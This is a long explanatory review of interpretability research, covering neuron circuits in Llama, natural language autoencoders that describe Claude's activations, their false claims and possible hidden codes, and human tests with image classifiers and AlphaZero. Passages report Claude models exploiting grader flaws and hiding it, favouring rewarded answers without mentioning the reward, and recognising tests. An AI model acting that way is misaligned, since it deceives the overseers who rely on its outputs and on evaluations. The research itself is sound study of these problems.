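One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Llama continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but with "crucial" if the six neurons are deleted. Across thousands of texts that end in "an", deleting the group gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only the group and four of the generally influential neurons, and deleting the roughly 86,000 others in those layers, gave 0.053. Deleting any one of the six made almost no difference, because the others had the same effect. This redundancy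 could also explain why changing single GPT-2 XL neurons did so little in 2023.

The program found thousands of groups, including nine neurons that determine whether "is" or "are" follows "there", 32 that close parentheses, and eight that add numbers. The addition group resembles one described in work that Shilov and colleagues cite. In that work, Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in one layer of the same model that add in base ten and also compute answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. Those neurons fall into groups with different periods, similar to the frequencies in the small networks that learned modular addition.

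These explanations are short, readable and supported by good causal evidence, but they don't yet cover much of what the model does. With at most 128 neurons per group, the groups explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of new texts, at least four layers on 8.7 percent, and at least twelve layers on 3.3 percent. Llama has 32 layers, and the attention heads and all the layers outside the test ran as usual. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining 90 percent of texts involve computations that no small group of neurons performs, or whether the search missed the groups.

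Longer circuits also need more reliable descriptions. If each description has a 90 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, a 12-neuron circuit has only a 28 percent chance of having every description right. Redundancy makes a wrong description less harmful to the predictions, because five correctly described neurons can outweigh one that is described wrongly, but this also makes the error harder to notice.

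Gauderis and colleagues require explanations to be compositional, which means they have to work for the whole as well as for the parts. Goodfire's descriptions explain individual parts reasonably well when those parts are strongly active. But when Paulo and Belrose tried to rebuild one whole layer from descriptions of its parts, the result was about as good as leaving the layer out. Until someone repeats that experiment with better descriptions, the evidence that the whole can be explained readably comes mostly from examples like "an", which involve simple behaviour and few parts.

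## Translating a model's internal state into text and back

Goodfire's descriptions cover one neuron each. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes the entire list of numbers in the residual stream at one position, using a few short paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues presented the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and applied it to Anthropic's Claude models.

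A description has at most about 500 tokens, so a person can read it in a minute and a half. Checking whether it is true is harder, because nobody has a correct description to compare it with. Anthropic instead tests whether a second model can reconstruct the original internal state from the text.

### The round trip

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation. It receives a prompt asking what the activation contains, with the activation inserted in place of one token's embedding. The second, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It receives the description but not the original text, and a final linear step turns its own last activation into an estimate of the original activation.

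Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

L = average of ‖h − r(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, z is the description, and r(z) is what the reconstructor makes of it. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

where m is the average of all the activations. An FVE of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor had an error of 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

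The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer tries different descriptions, and training makes those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

The formula for L doesn't require z to be English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both models on summaries before the main training. To get the summaries, they showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each one. Claude never saw an activation, so its answers were summaries of the text. The verbalizer learned to produce the summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This step alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

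Training the pair together raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A penalty for drifting too far from the verbalizer's initial style helped keep the text readable.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line about grabbing a carrot that Lindsey and colleagues had used to study planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They ran the NLA on the line break, before Opus had written any of the next line, and the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

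To test whether this mattered, they changed the rhyme by editing the description.

1. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese".
2. The reconstructor turned the original and the edited description into two activations.
3. They subtracted one from the other and added the difference, Δ, to Opus's residual stream at the line break.

The new activation was

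h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖, with Δ = r(edited) − r(original)

where α sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, Opus stopped using "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is weaker evidence than the swaps used to test causal abstraction, because the researchers could choose how strongly to push the activation. When they replaced it entirely with the one rebuilt from the "mouse" description, Opus's rhyme did not change, though the same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. A push toward "mouse" might also make the word more likely for reasons unrelated to a plan.

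A second experiment avoids that last problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the difference as before. This made odd answers much more common than a random push did. The edit didn't name any number, so it couldn't simply have promoted one. But the setup is fragile, and the original behaviour did not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

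In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that the state influenced the choice of number. They doubt that it has to be the belief about rewards that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest. It could also be a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers, and the same push would affect any of these in the same direction.

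### How many of the claims are true

The description that correctly mentioned a rabbit also quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which were not in the prompt. Researchers call such invented details confabulations.

To measure how common false claims are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the text that Opus had read. About 64 percent of claims about themes were true, compared with 28 percent of claims about named people or things and 24 percent of claims about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were on topic. For example, the NLA's description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The share of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training.

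The smaller NLAs that Anthropic released publicly do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four of them in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* and found that 76 to 93 percent of the NLAs' claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. When they trained their own NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and badly written sentences became more common as the FVE rose.

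Part of the explanation may be that the activations don't contain the details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) audited the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and found that simple probes recovered the general subject of a text from the activations about three times as accurately as they recovered specific facts. When the details are missing, a verbalizer that has learned to write specific, fluent English has to guess them.

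The training does little to discourage guessing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, but the results for individual texts were too noisy to use the reconstructor as a fact-checker. Deleting a false claim on the right topic also did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld point out that we should expect this if the score rewards closeness to the subject and truth helps only because true claims tend to be close.

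Dingeto replaced each claim with a false alternative instead of deleting it. The replacement made a clear difference to the reconstruction for only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound, because the method isn't very sensitive. In a control test with a topic that the activations did contain, it detected the topic only 28 percent of the time.

### Looking for hidden codes

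A verbalizer and a reconstructor that train together could develop a private language, in which the text looks like ordinary English but the reconstructor relies on the order of the paragraphs or an unusual choice of synonyms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the paragraphs, paraphrasing them, and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE more, but shortening also removes ordinary information.

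These tests would detect a code that depends on wording, but they could easily miss one that depends on false statements, because a good translation preserves them. If the verbalizer always wrote "Portugal" for texts about Peru, the reconstructor could learn to interpret "Portugal" as Peru, in French as well as in English.

Dingeto found codes of roughly this kind in small artificial models, where the correct content of every activation was known exactly. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor came to depend on false wording. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen that verbalizer's output, the coded claims affected the reconstruction far less, but the true claims that had mattered before still mattered. Nobody has shown that the Claude NLAs contain such codes, but Anthropic's tests don't rule them out.

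### Starting from false summaries

In the summer of 2026, two researchers used Anthropic's code and Qwen2.5-7B to test how much the initial summaries matter. They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The verbalizer learned to end its descriptions with the sentence, but stopped doing so within the first eighth of the joint training. The sentence didn't help the reconstructor because it was the same for every activation, and it took up space.

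They then asked Claude for summaries in which every statement was false. For example, a summary might describe a Latin American craft as the invention of Portuguese fishing villages. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the NLA that started from false summaries ended with nearly the same FVE as the normal one, but with about a tenth as many true claims.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
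|---|---|---|
| FVE before joint training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

(The study calls these claims "plausible", but it means that they are true of the source text. Jacovi and Goldberg use the word for explanations that people find convincing.)

Joint training removed the remark about Carthage because it was useless, but kept most of the false statements. It even made the normal NLA less truthful. The researchers suggest two reasons why false descriptions can work so well.

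The first is that a few true words may be enough, and the rest of the description may contribute very little. Even when Claude was trying to get everything wrong, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. In a quick side experiment, an NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, the one about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

The other possibility is that the false statements follow a pattern. Claude probably makes different false statements about a cookery text than about a legal one, and the reconstructor can learn which statements go with which kind of text. Dingeto's artificial models show that a pair can learn to communicate in this way, but they don't show that it happened here. Both explanations could be true.

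The study is limited because Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model and the researchers used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had. The NLA for Opus 4.6 makes far more true claims, yet its FVE is only 0.61. This is good news for anyone who uses the Opus NLA, but also further evidence that FVE is a poor measure of whether an NLA's claims are true.

### Identifying a state and describing it

Sviatoslav Chalnev, who independently invented a very similar method, found that its descriptions were specific enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 in 95.7 percent of cases. Chalnev, quoted in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, says this result mostly confirms "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

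Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description that lists words that activate a state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", followed by the claim that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the state from the list alone. Someone could then replace the claim, which matters more to a reader, with a false account of what the state is for without lowering the score much. An experimenter could tell the two accounts apart by altering the state and watching the output.

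Gauderis and colleagues require that each part of a model can be rebuilt from its explanation. NLAs show that this requirement is too weak if the reconstructor can learn its own way of decoding the explanation. Much of the match between the explanation and the activations can then come from the reconstructor, as it came from the complicated maps for untrained Pythia models.

An outside reader provides a better test, and NLAs do fairly well on it. Lek and colleagues gave descriptions from the released NLAs to a different language model that had not been trained with them. This model could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time from the description alone. The descriptions therefore contain a lot of information that an outside reader can understand, although they also contain a lot that is made up.

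### The Russian replies

In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes rather than literally, and confirming any finding by another method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it also appears in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and they treat the method as a way to generate hypotheses.

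The best example comes from early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, a distressed user who mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the text, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. Across five conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model switched to it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

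The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but mistakenly left the replies in the original language. They searched the data and found examples of this.

The discovery is strong evidence that NLAs can help researchers look in the right place, but weaker evidence that the model suspected the user of being Russian. If the activations had reflected only that a Russian reply was likely, the descriptions would probably still have mentioned Russian, and the faulty data would still have existed.

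NLAs have also helped in a more controlled test. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide this. An AI agent then had to work out what caused the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. When the agent had no access to the training data, it succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent without one.

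Šekrst and Geld object that the advice to confirm findings is hardest to follow where it matters most. Researchers can search training data for the cause of a Russian reply, but they have no independent record of whether a model secretly believes it is being tested. For example, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the test prompts more realistic, the figures tended to fall. That is reassuring, but Šekrst and Geld note that the same would happen if the state only registered how artificial a prompt looked.

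### A state at one layer

Even a perfectly true NLA description would leave out most of what an explanation of a computation should contain, because it covers only the residual stream at one layer and one position. It does not show how the model produced that state or what later layers do with it.

The choice of layer can determine what a reader finds. In the test with the chocolate recipes, an NLA that read a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the hidden motive, sometimes by naming the invented research paper that the model had learned about the flaws from. NLAs that read a layer two thirds of the way up mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them.

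Another case shows how an NLA can suggest what to look for in an attribution graph. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator they had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had already worked out the answer and was relying on it. An attribution graph then showed that the model attended more strongly to its earlier answer than to the calculator's.

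In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether NLAs help predict what a model will do, which is close to the definition of understanding used here. They collected odd behaviour from real conversations and looked for changes to the prompt that would stop it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts when two variables were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". An AI agent then had to judge whether a given change would alter the behaviour.

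Agents that could consult an NLA did no better than agents that saw only the conversation. Neither sparse autoencoders nor a third method helped, and the result was the same for two target models and three families of agents. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that the first caused the second for only 0.6 percent of the changes that had an effect.

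This is the most discouraging result about NLAs so far, although it concerns only one kind of prediction. The agents could already read the conversation, which contains much of the same information. A description may be more useful when the model's activations contain information that a reader of the text would miss. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found some evidence of this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess the date a book was written, a blogger's age, or an essayist's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself.

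### Attempts to reduce the false claims

Several groups have tried to make the descriptions more truthful by changing the training. Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task. Suppose an activation could point left, right, up or down, and a description correctly narrows this to left or right. Under the original task, the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than it would be without the description, because left and right average to zero. The verbalizer therefore gets no reward for useful information. In Flow-NLA, the version by Lek and colleagues, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the description helps a great deal because it rules out up.

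| Model | Claims without support, standard NLA | Claims without support, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions stayed about as informative as before, but most of their claims still had no support in the text. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward doesn't directly favour true statements either.

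In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct the source text from an activation rather than describe the activation. They rewarded reconstructions that got names and numbers right and let another model answer questions about the original text. This beat the best earlier method by up to 17 percentage points on questions about the main idea and 9 on questions about details, though the output became much more repetitive. A reader can check the reconstruction word for word, but it shows only which parts of the input the activation preserves, not what the model being explained has inferred from them.

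Dingeto instead trained the model under study so that simple probes could read certain words from its activations. The probes can then check the verbalizer without relying on the reconstructor, but only for content chosen in advance. In a version of Pythia with 160 million parameters, a probe scored a true claim above a false one 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without the special training.

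The most direct approach is to reward true claims. When Bazzani and Mossing did this throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For example, it described an announcement about Korean classes as an "academic event or presentation announcement". When they instead trained normally for 500 rounds and rewarded accuracy only in the next 50, the claims became substantially more accurate and the text only a little vaguer. Giving the verbalizer activations from many layers instead of one also helped on some tests.

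In this last phase, Claude Opus 4.8 compares each description with the source text and with several continuations that the model might write. Claims that Opus cannot check, including any about the model's inner state, do not affect the score. The improvement therefore applies to claims about the text, which a careful reader could already have checked. No one knows whether it carries over to claims about the model's reasoning, because there is no reliable way to tell whether those are true.

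## Tests of whether people understand: image classifiers and chess

Language models judged most of the descriptions of single neurons, and AI agents made the predictions in Karvonen and colleagues' test of natural language autoencoders, so neither test shows whether a person could use the explanations. People can find a faithful explanation useless or approve of a plausible one that misleads them. To find out which explanations people understand, researchers have to measure what people can do with them.

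Image classifiers suit these experiments because anyone can look at a photograph and guess what a classifier will call it.

### Explanations that change with the photographs

One common way to explain an image classifier is to list the concepts that make an answer more or less likely. A researcher runs the classifier on a second set of photographs, called a probe dataset, in which people have labelled concepts such as beds, trees and walls. The researcher then fits a weighted sum of these concepts to the classifier's answers. If "bed" has a large positive weight in the sum for "bedroom", the classifier tends to answer "bedroom" when a photograph contains a bed.

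*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used two probe datasets to produce two explanations of the same classifier, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The main concepts for a hockey arena included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with the first dataset, but were a plaything and a road with the second. The second explanation of cornfields also gave weight to dogs, which appear in 12 percent of the second dataset's photographs and 0.5 percent of the first's.

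Labels for single neurons also changed with the dataset. Of 123 neurons that the researchers labelled with both datasets, 60 got very different labels. One neuron was labelled a pool-table detector with the first dataset and a horse detector with the second.

The researchers also questioned whether a classifier could be using the listed concepts. Explaining "bathroom" by a toilet, a shower and a bathtub suggests that the network recognises these objects first and then infers the room. But when the researchers trained simple models to detect the concepts from a network's activations, all five main concepts for "bathroom" were harder to detect than bathrooms were. This casts doubt on the explanation but doesn't refute it, because a network can make some use of an object it detects poorly. The lists can't show whether the network uses the concepts, because they record correlations, as ProPublica's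 formula for COMPAS did.

### A limit of 32 concepts

Methods of this kind had used between 112 and 1,197 concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to find out how many concepts people can work with.

Each participant saw ten photographs and marked which of the listed concepts each one contained. A computer used these marks to calculate a score for each of four possible scenes, and the participant then guessed which scene the classifier had predicted. Separate groups worked with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A fourth group got no concepts, only example photographs that the classifier had assigned to each scene.

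| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Classifier's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

Guessing would give 25 percent. For the concept groups, a computer added up each scene's score, and the last column counts the highest-scoring scene as the participant's prediction. The researchers used only photographs on which correct marks would have led to the classifier's actual answer, so the explanations matched the classifier's answer on every photograph. People still got more than a third of the predictions wrong because they missed concepts or saw ones that weren't there. The lists beat the example photographs by 3 to 5 percentage points, which is small compared with the differences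 between participants.

The limit comes mainly from a second task, in which participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts agreed with the classifier and picked the one they preferred. Eight concepts got 28 percent of the choices, 16 got 33 percent, 32 got 21 percent and 64 got 6 percent. The researchers concluded that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts.

This is better evidence of what people will tolerate than of what they can do. Prediction accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and nobody made predictions with 64. Most participants also knew little about machine learning, and the researchers expect that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list in return for more accuracy.

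### Measuring the exchange

In a follow-up, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, turned the two aims into separate settings. Their method chooses a fixed number of concepts, 16 or 32, and minimises

λ₁ × (mismatch with the classifier's output) + λ₂ × (mismatch with the concept labels)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each mismatch counts. For faithfulness, the user decides whether the explanation must match all the classifier's scores or only its top answer. For understandability, the user decides what form a concept takes. The easiest form to understand is yes or no (there is a bed), followed by a probability, and then by a number of any size.

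The table gives the average distance between the explanation's scores and the classifier's, for explanations that had to match all the scores.

| Classifier's task | Yes-or-no concepts | Concepts as any number |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 4.20 | 0.93 |
| 16 groups of scenes | 2.95 | 1.26 |
| Individual scenes | 4.12 | 2.20 |

Requiring yes-or-no concepts made the mismatch roughly two to four and a half times as large. The pattern was less regular for explanations that had to match only the classifier's top answer. On the indoor-outdoor task, the yes-or-no version of these explanations was closer to the classifier's scores than the other version (7.13 against 15.08), although neither had to match the scores.

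Some of the extra faithfulness probably comes from concepts that no longer mean what their names suggest. The yes-or-no values are people's labels, so "bed" means only that there is a bed. But if "bed" can be any number calculated from the network's activations, it can also carry information about other things in the room, as Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge. The complicated maps for untrained Pythia models raised a similar problem.

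The settings also change the content of the explanation. The ten most important concepts for a scene under one setting typically included only one or two of the top ten under another. With yes-or-no concepts, the main ones for "bedroom" were a bed, a pillow and the absence of a building when the explanation had to match all the scores, but a cap, a buffet and a saucepan when it had to match only the top answer. Both lists have the form that the method rates as most understandable, but a reader would probably learn much less from the second.

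### Learning to predict a classifier

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues tested heatmaps like the saliency maps in Rudin's example of the husky and the flute. They gave each of 1,150 people one of three tasks.

In each of three training sessions, a participant saw five images with the classifier's answers and the heatmaps. The participant then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without heatmaps. Hiding the heatmaps matters because an explanation can give away the answer without helping anyone understand the classifier. One comparison group saw no heatmaps, and another saw heatmaps that didn't depend on the classifier.

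| Task | No heatmap | Unrelated heatmap | Best of six heatmap methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 61.4% | 84.1% |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 86.3% |
| Two species of fox | 58.8% | 48.5% | 62.6% |

These are the accuracies after the third session. The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and heatmaps made this much easier to discover. Heatmaps also helped with the leaves. None of the six methods gave a significant improvement on the foxes, where half of the classifier's answers in the test were wrong.

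The researchers then checked whether the more faithful methods had helped people more. They measured faithfulness by removing the most highlighted pixels and seeing how far the classifier's score fell. The methods with the best faithfulness scores were often among the least useful. This is weak evidence that faithfulness hinders understanding, because there were only six methods and such scores favour heatmap methods that remove pixels in the same way as the test. But it does show that methods with good faithfulness scores still need to be tested on people.

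Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed on the foxes because a heatmap shows which parts of an image affected the classifier's decision, but not which features of those parts mattered. If an ear is highlighted, the classifier could have used its shape or its colour. In support of this, they found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

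### Choosing better parts

The trade-off in *UFO* applies to a given set of labelled concepts. Choosing different parts can sometimes improve both faithfulness and understandability. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with its principal components, which are weighted sums of neurons chosen so that the first few capture as much as possible of the variation in a layer's activations.

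For each neuron or component, 22 participants saw two rows of images, one arranged from low to high values and the other shuffled, and tried to pick the row that changed smoothly. They did better with components than with neurons in every layer. In one layer, accounting for 80 percent of the variation in the activations took 42 components or 2,782 neurons. An advantage for components is guaranteed here because they are defined by how much variation they capture. In most layers, removing the strongest components hurt the classifier's accuracy more than removing the strongest neurons, which is more informative than the comparison of variation.

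The participants' task was quite easy, however. Someone can see that a row of images changes smoothly without being able to name what is changing or predict AlexNet's output. Dey and colleagues treat seeing the order as the minimum a person needs to interpret a component, which seems right.

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, built the concepts into the classifier. They inserted a sparse autoencoder into an image classifier and made the later layers use only the rebuilt activations. The other layers are of a special type whose output, for any one image, is exactly a weighted sum of its inputs. As a result,

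score for a class = sum of the contributions of all the concepts

and each concept's activation is likewise a sum of contributions from the pixels. In one example, a concept for the colour yellow supplied 4.3 percent of the score for "school bus".

The classifier runs on the simplified activations, so the explanation needs no error term, unlike the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Simplifying the activations lowered accuracy by less than 3 percent, and the explanation is exact only for the modified classifier. The weights in these sums also change from image to image, so the sum shows how much yellow contributed but not why it contributed that much.

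To test the contributions, the researchers deleted concepts in order of importance. The classifier's scores and accuracy fell faster than when the researchers ordered the concepts by other measures of importance. They also showed 38 volunteers the ten images that activated each concept most, and asked them to rate on a five-point scale how interpretable the concept was. The volunteers rated the concepts well above the classifier's ordinary channels (the counterparts of neurons in this kind of network).

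Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that highlighting the relevant pixels raised ratings by about half a point on average for early-layer concepts that had scored 2.5 or lower without highlights. Concepts chosen for low ratings will tend to score higher with a second group of raters even without highlights, so some of the increase may be due to chance.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

The classifier studies used concepts that people already had, or tested whether people could recognise meaning in what the network had learned. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to teach people something new. Their program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and plays better than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already found that many human chess concepts can be read from its network, although it was not trained on human games.

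Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that human players lack. They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers compared the activations along the chosen continuation (z⁺) with those along weaker ones that it rejected (z⁻), and looked for a direction v in the activations that satisfied

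v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Many directions can satisfy this, so they chose the one with the smallest total of absolute weights, which tends to set most of the weights to zero. A direction found this way represents something that AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of than the alternatives. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)

The researchers then applied two filters to the concepts. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. This student network was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20 percent of the concept's example positions. The researchers trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. They counted a concept as teachable if the student improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

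The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through AlphaZero's network. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its direction more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. Because the novelty filter compares games rather than players' knowledge, a concept that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could also pass.

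The researchers also checked that such directions affect AlphaZero's play. They used puzzles on known strategic themes, found a direction for each theme, and pushed AlphaZero's activations along it. AlphaZero then solved more of the puzzles on that theme. This supports the method but is only indirect evidence about the new concepts, because no ready-made puzzles exist for them.

### Four grandmasters

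The new concepts had no names, so Schut and colleagues used examples to teach them to the grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and some of its calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

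The study reports percentages but does not identify which player is which. The puzzle counts below follow from those percentages and the number of puzzles at each stage.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 5 |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) | 3 |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 2 |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) | 1 |

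Together they gave 13 correct answers out of 52 before seeing AlphaZero's answers and 24 out of 52 afterwards. Luck alone would rarely produce a gain this large if the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, but the researchers acknowledge that difficulty may have varied. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's answers in between, or who saw its answers to unrelated puzzles. We therefore can't tell whether the grandmasters improved by learning the concepts, by practising, or by learning that AlphaZero tends to prefer surprising moves. The test with the student network did include training on random positions as a comparison, and the student got somewhat better at random positions even when it had trained only on examples of one concept.

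The scoring may have understated how much the grandmasters learned. In the final stage, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then played a different one, which counted as wrong.

One concept combines improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the enemy king's protection, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster called the idea "clever". The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and solved two of four afterwards.

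Another concept involved playing for space despite having less material. The grandmaster who studied it found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one because the opponent had a reply that seemed to keep the extra material safe. In AlphaZero's evaluation, that reply left the opponent's rook badly placed.

The researchers described each concept afterwards in a sentence or two and calculated how strongly it was related to known ones, such as space and king safety. But the grandmasters learned from positions and moves, and the researchers used AlphaZero's concept only to select them. The results don't show whether the idea a player took from the examples is the one the direction represents.

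In the journal version of the study (2025), Schut and colleagues conclude that this kind of teaching "is possible at the highest human level". One genuine case would be enough to show this, and the first grandmaster's improvement is the best candidate. There are far too few results to estimate how well the method works in general.

### Predicting, approving and acting

Many studies ask people only whether they like an explanation. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), 100 people rated explanations of neurons in image classifiers on a scale from 1 to 5. Some rated "bird" as a highly precise explanation of one neuron, although most of the images showed that the neuron responded to birds' heads or wings.

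Fluent text makes such errors harder to notice. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to write explanations of an image classifier's decisions and asked 21 volunteers to rate their quality and helpfulness. In one photograph of a cheeseburger, a part of the network that responds to parallel wooden sticks, such as matchsticks, was active on the French fries. GPT-4o wrote that fries are often served with cheeseburgers and that this strengthened the classifier's confidence. GPT-4o supplied this sensible reason itself. The measurements showed only that a stick detector had contributed to the classifier's answer.

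Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, designed explanations around how people think. They interviewed ten people about how they spot fake product reviews, then had a language model explain a classifier's decisions in terms of the cues those people mentioned, such as personal detail and a coherent story. In a test with 166 participants, these explanations did better than highlighted words on understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.

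The researchers object to highlighted words because they often reflect statistical correlations the classifier has learned rather than cues that people find meaningful. But if the classifier relies on those correlations, the highlighted words are the more faithful explanation. The participants may have preferred an account of their own reasoning to one of the classifier's. These ratings measure plausibility, so they are not evidence of faithfulness.

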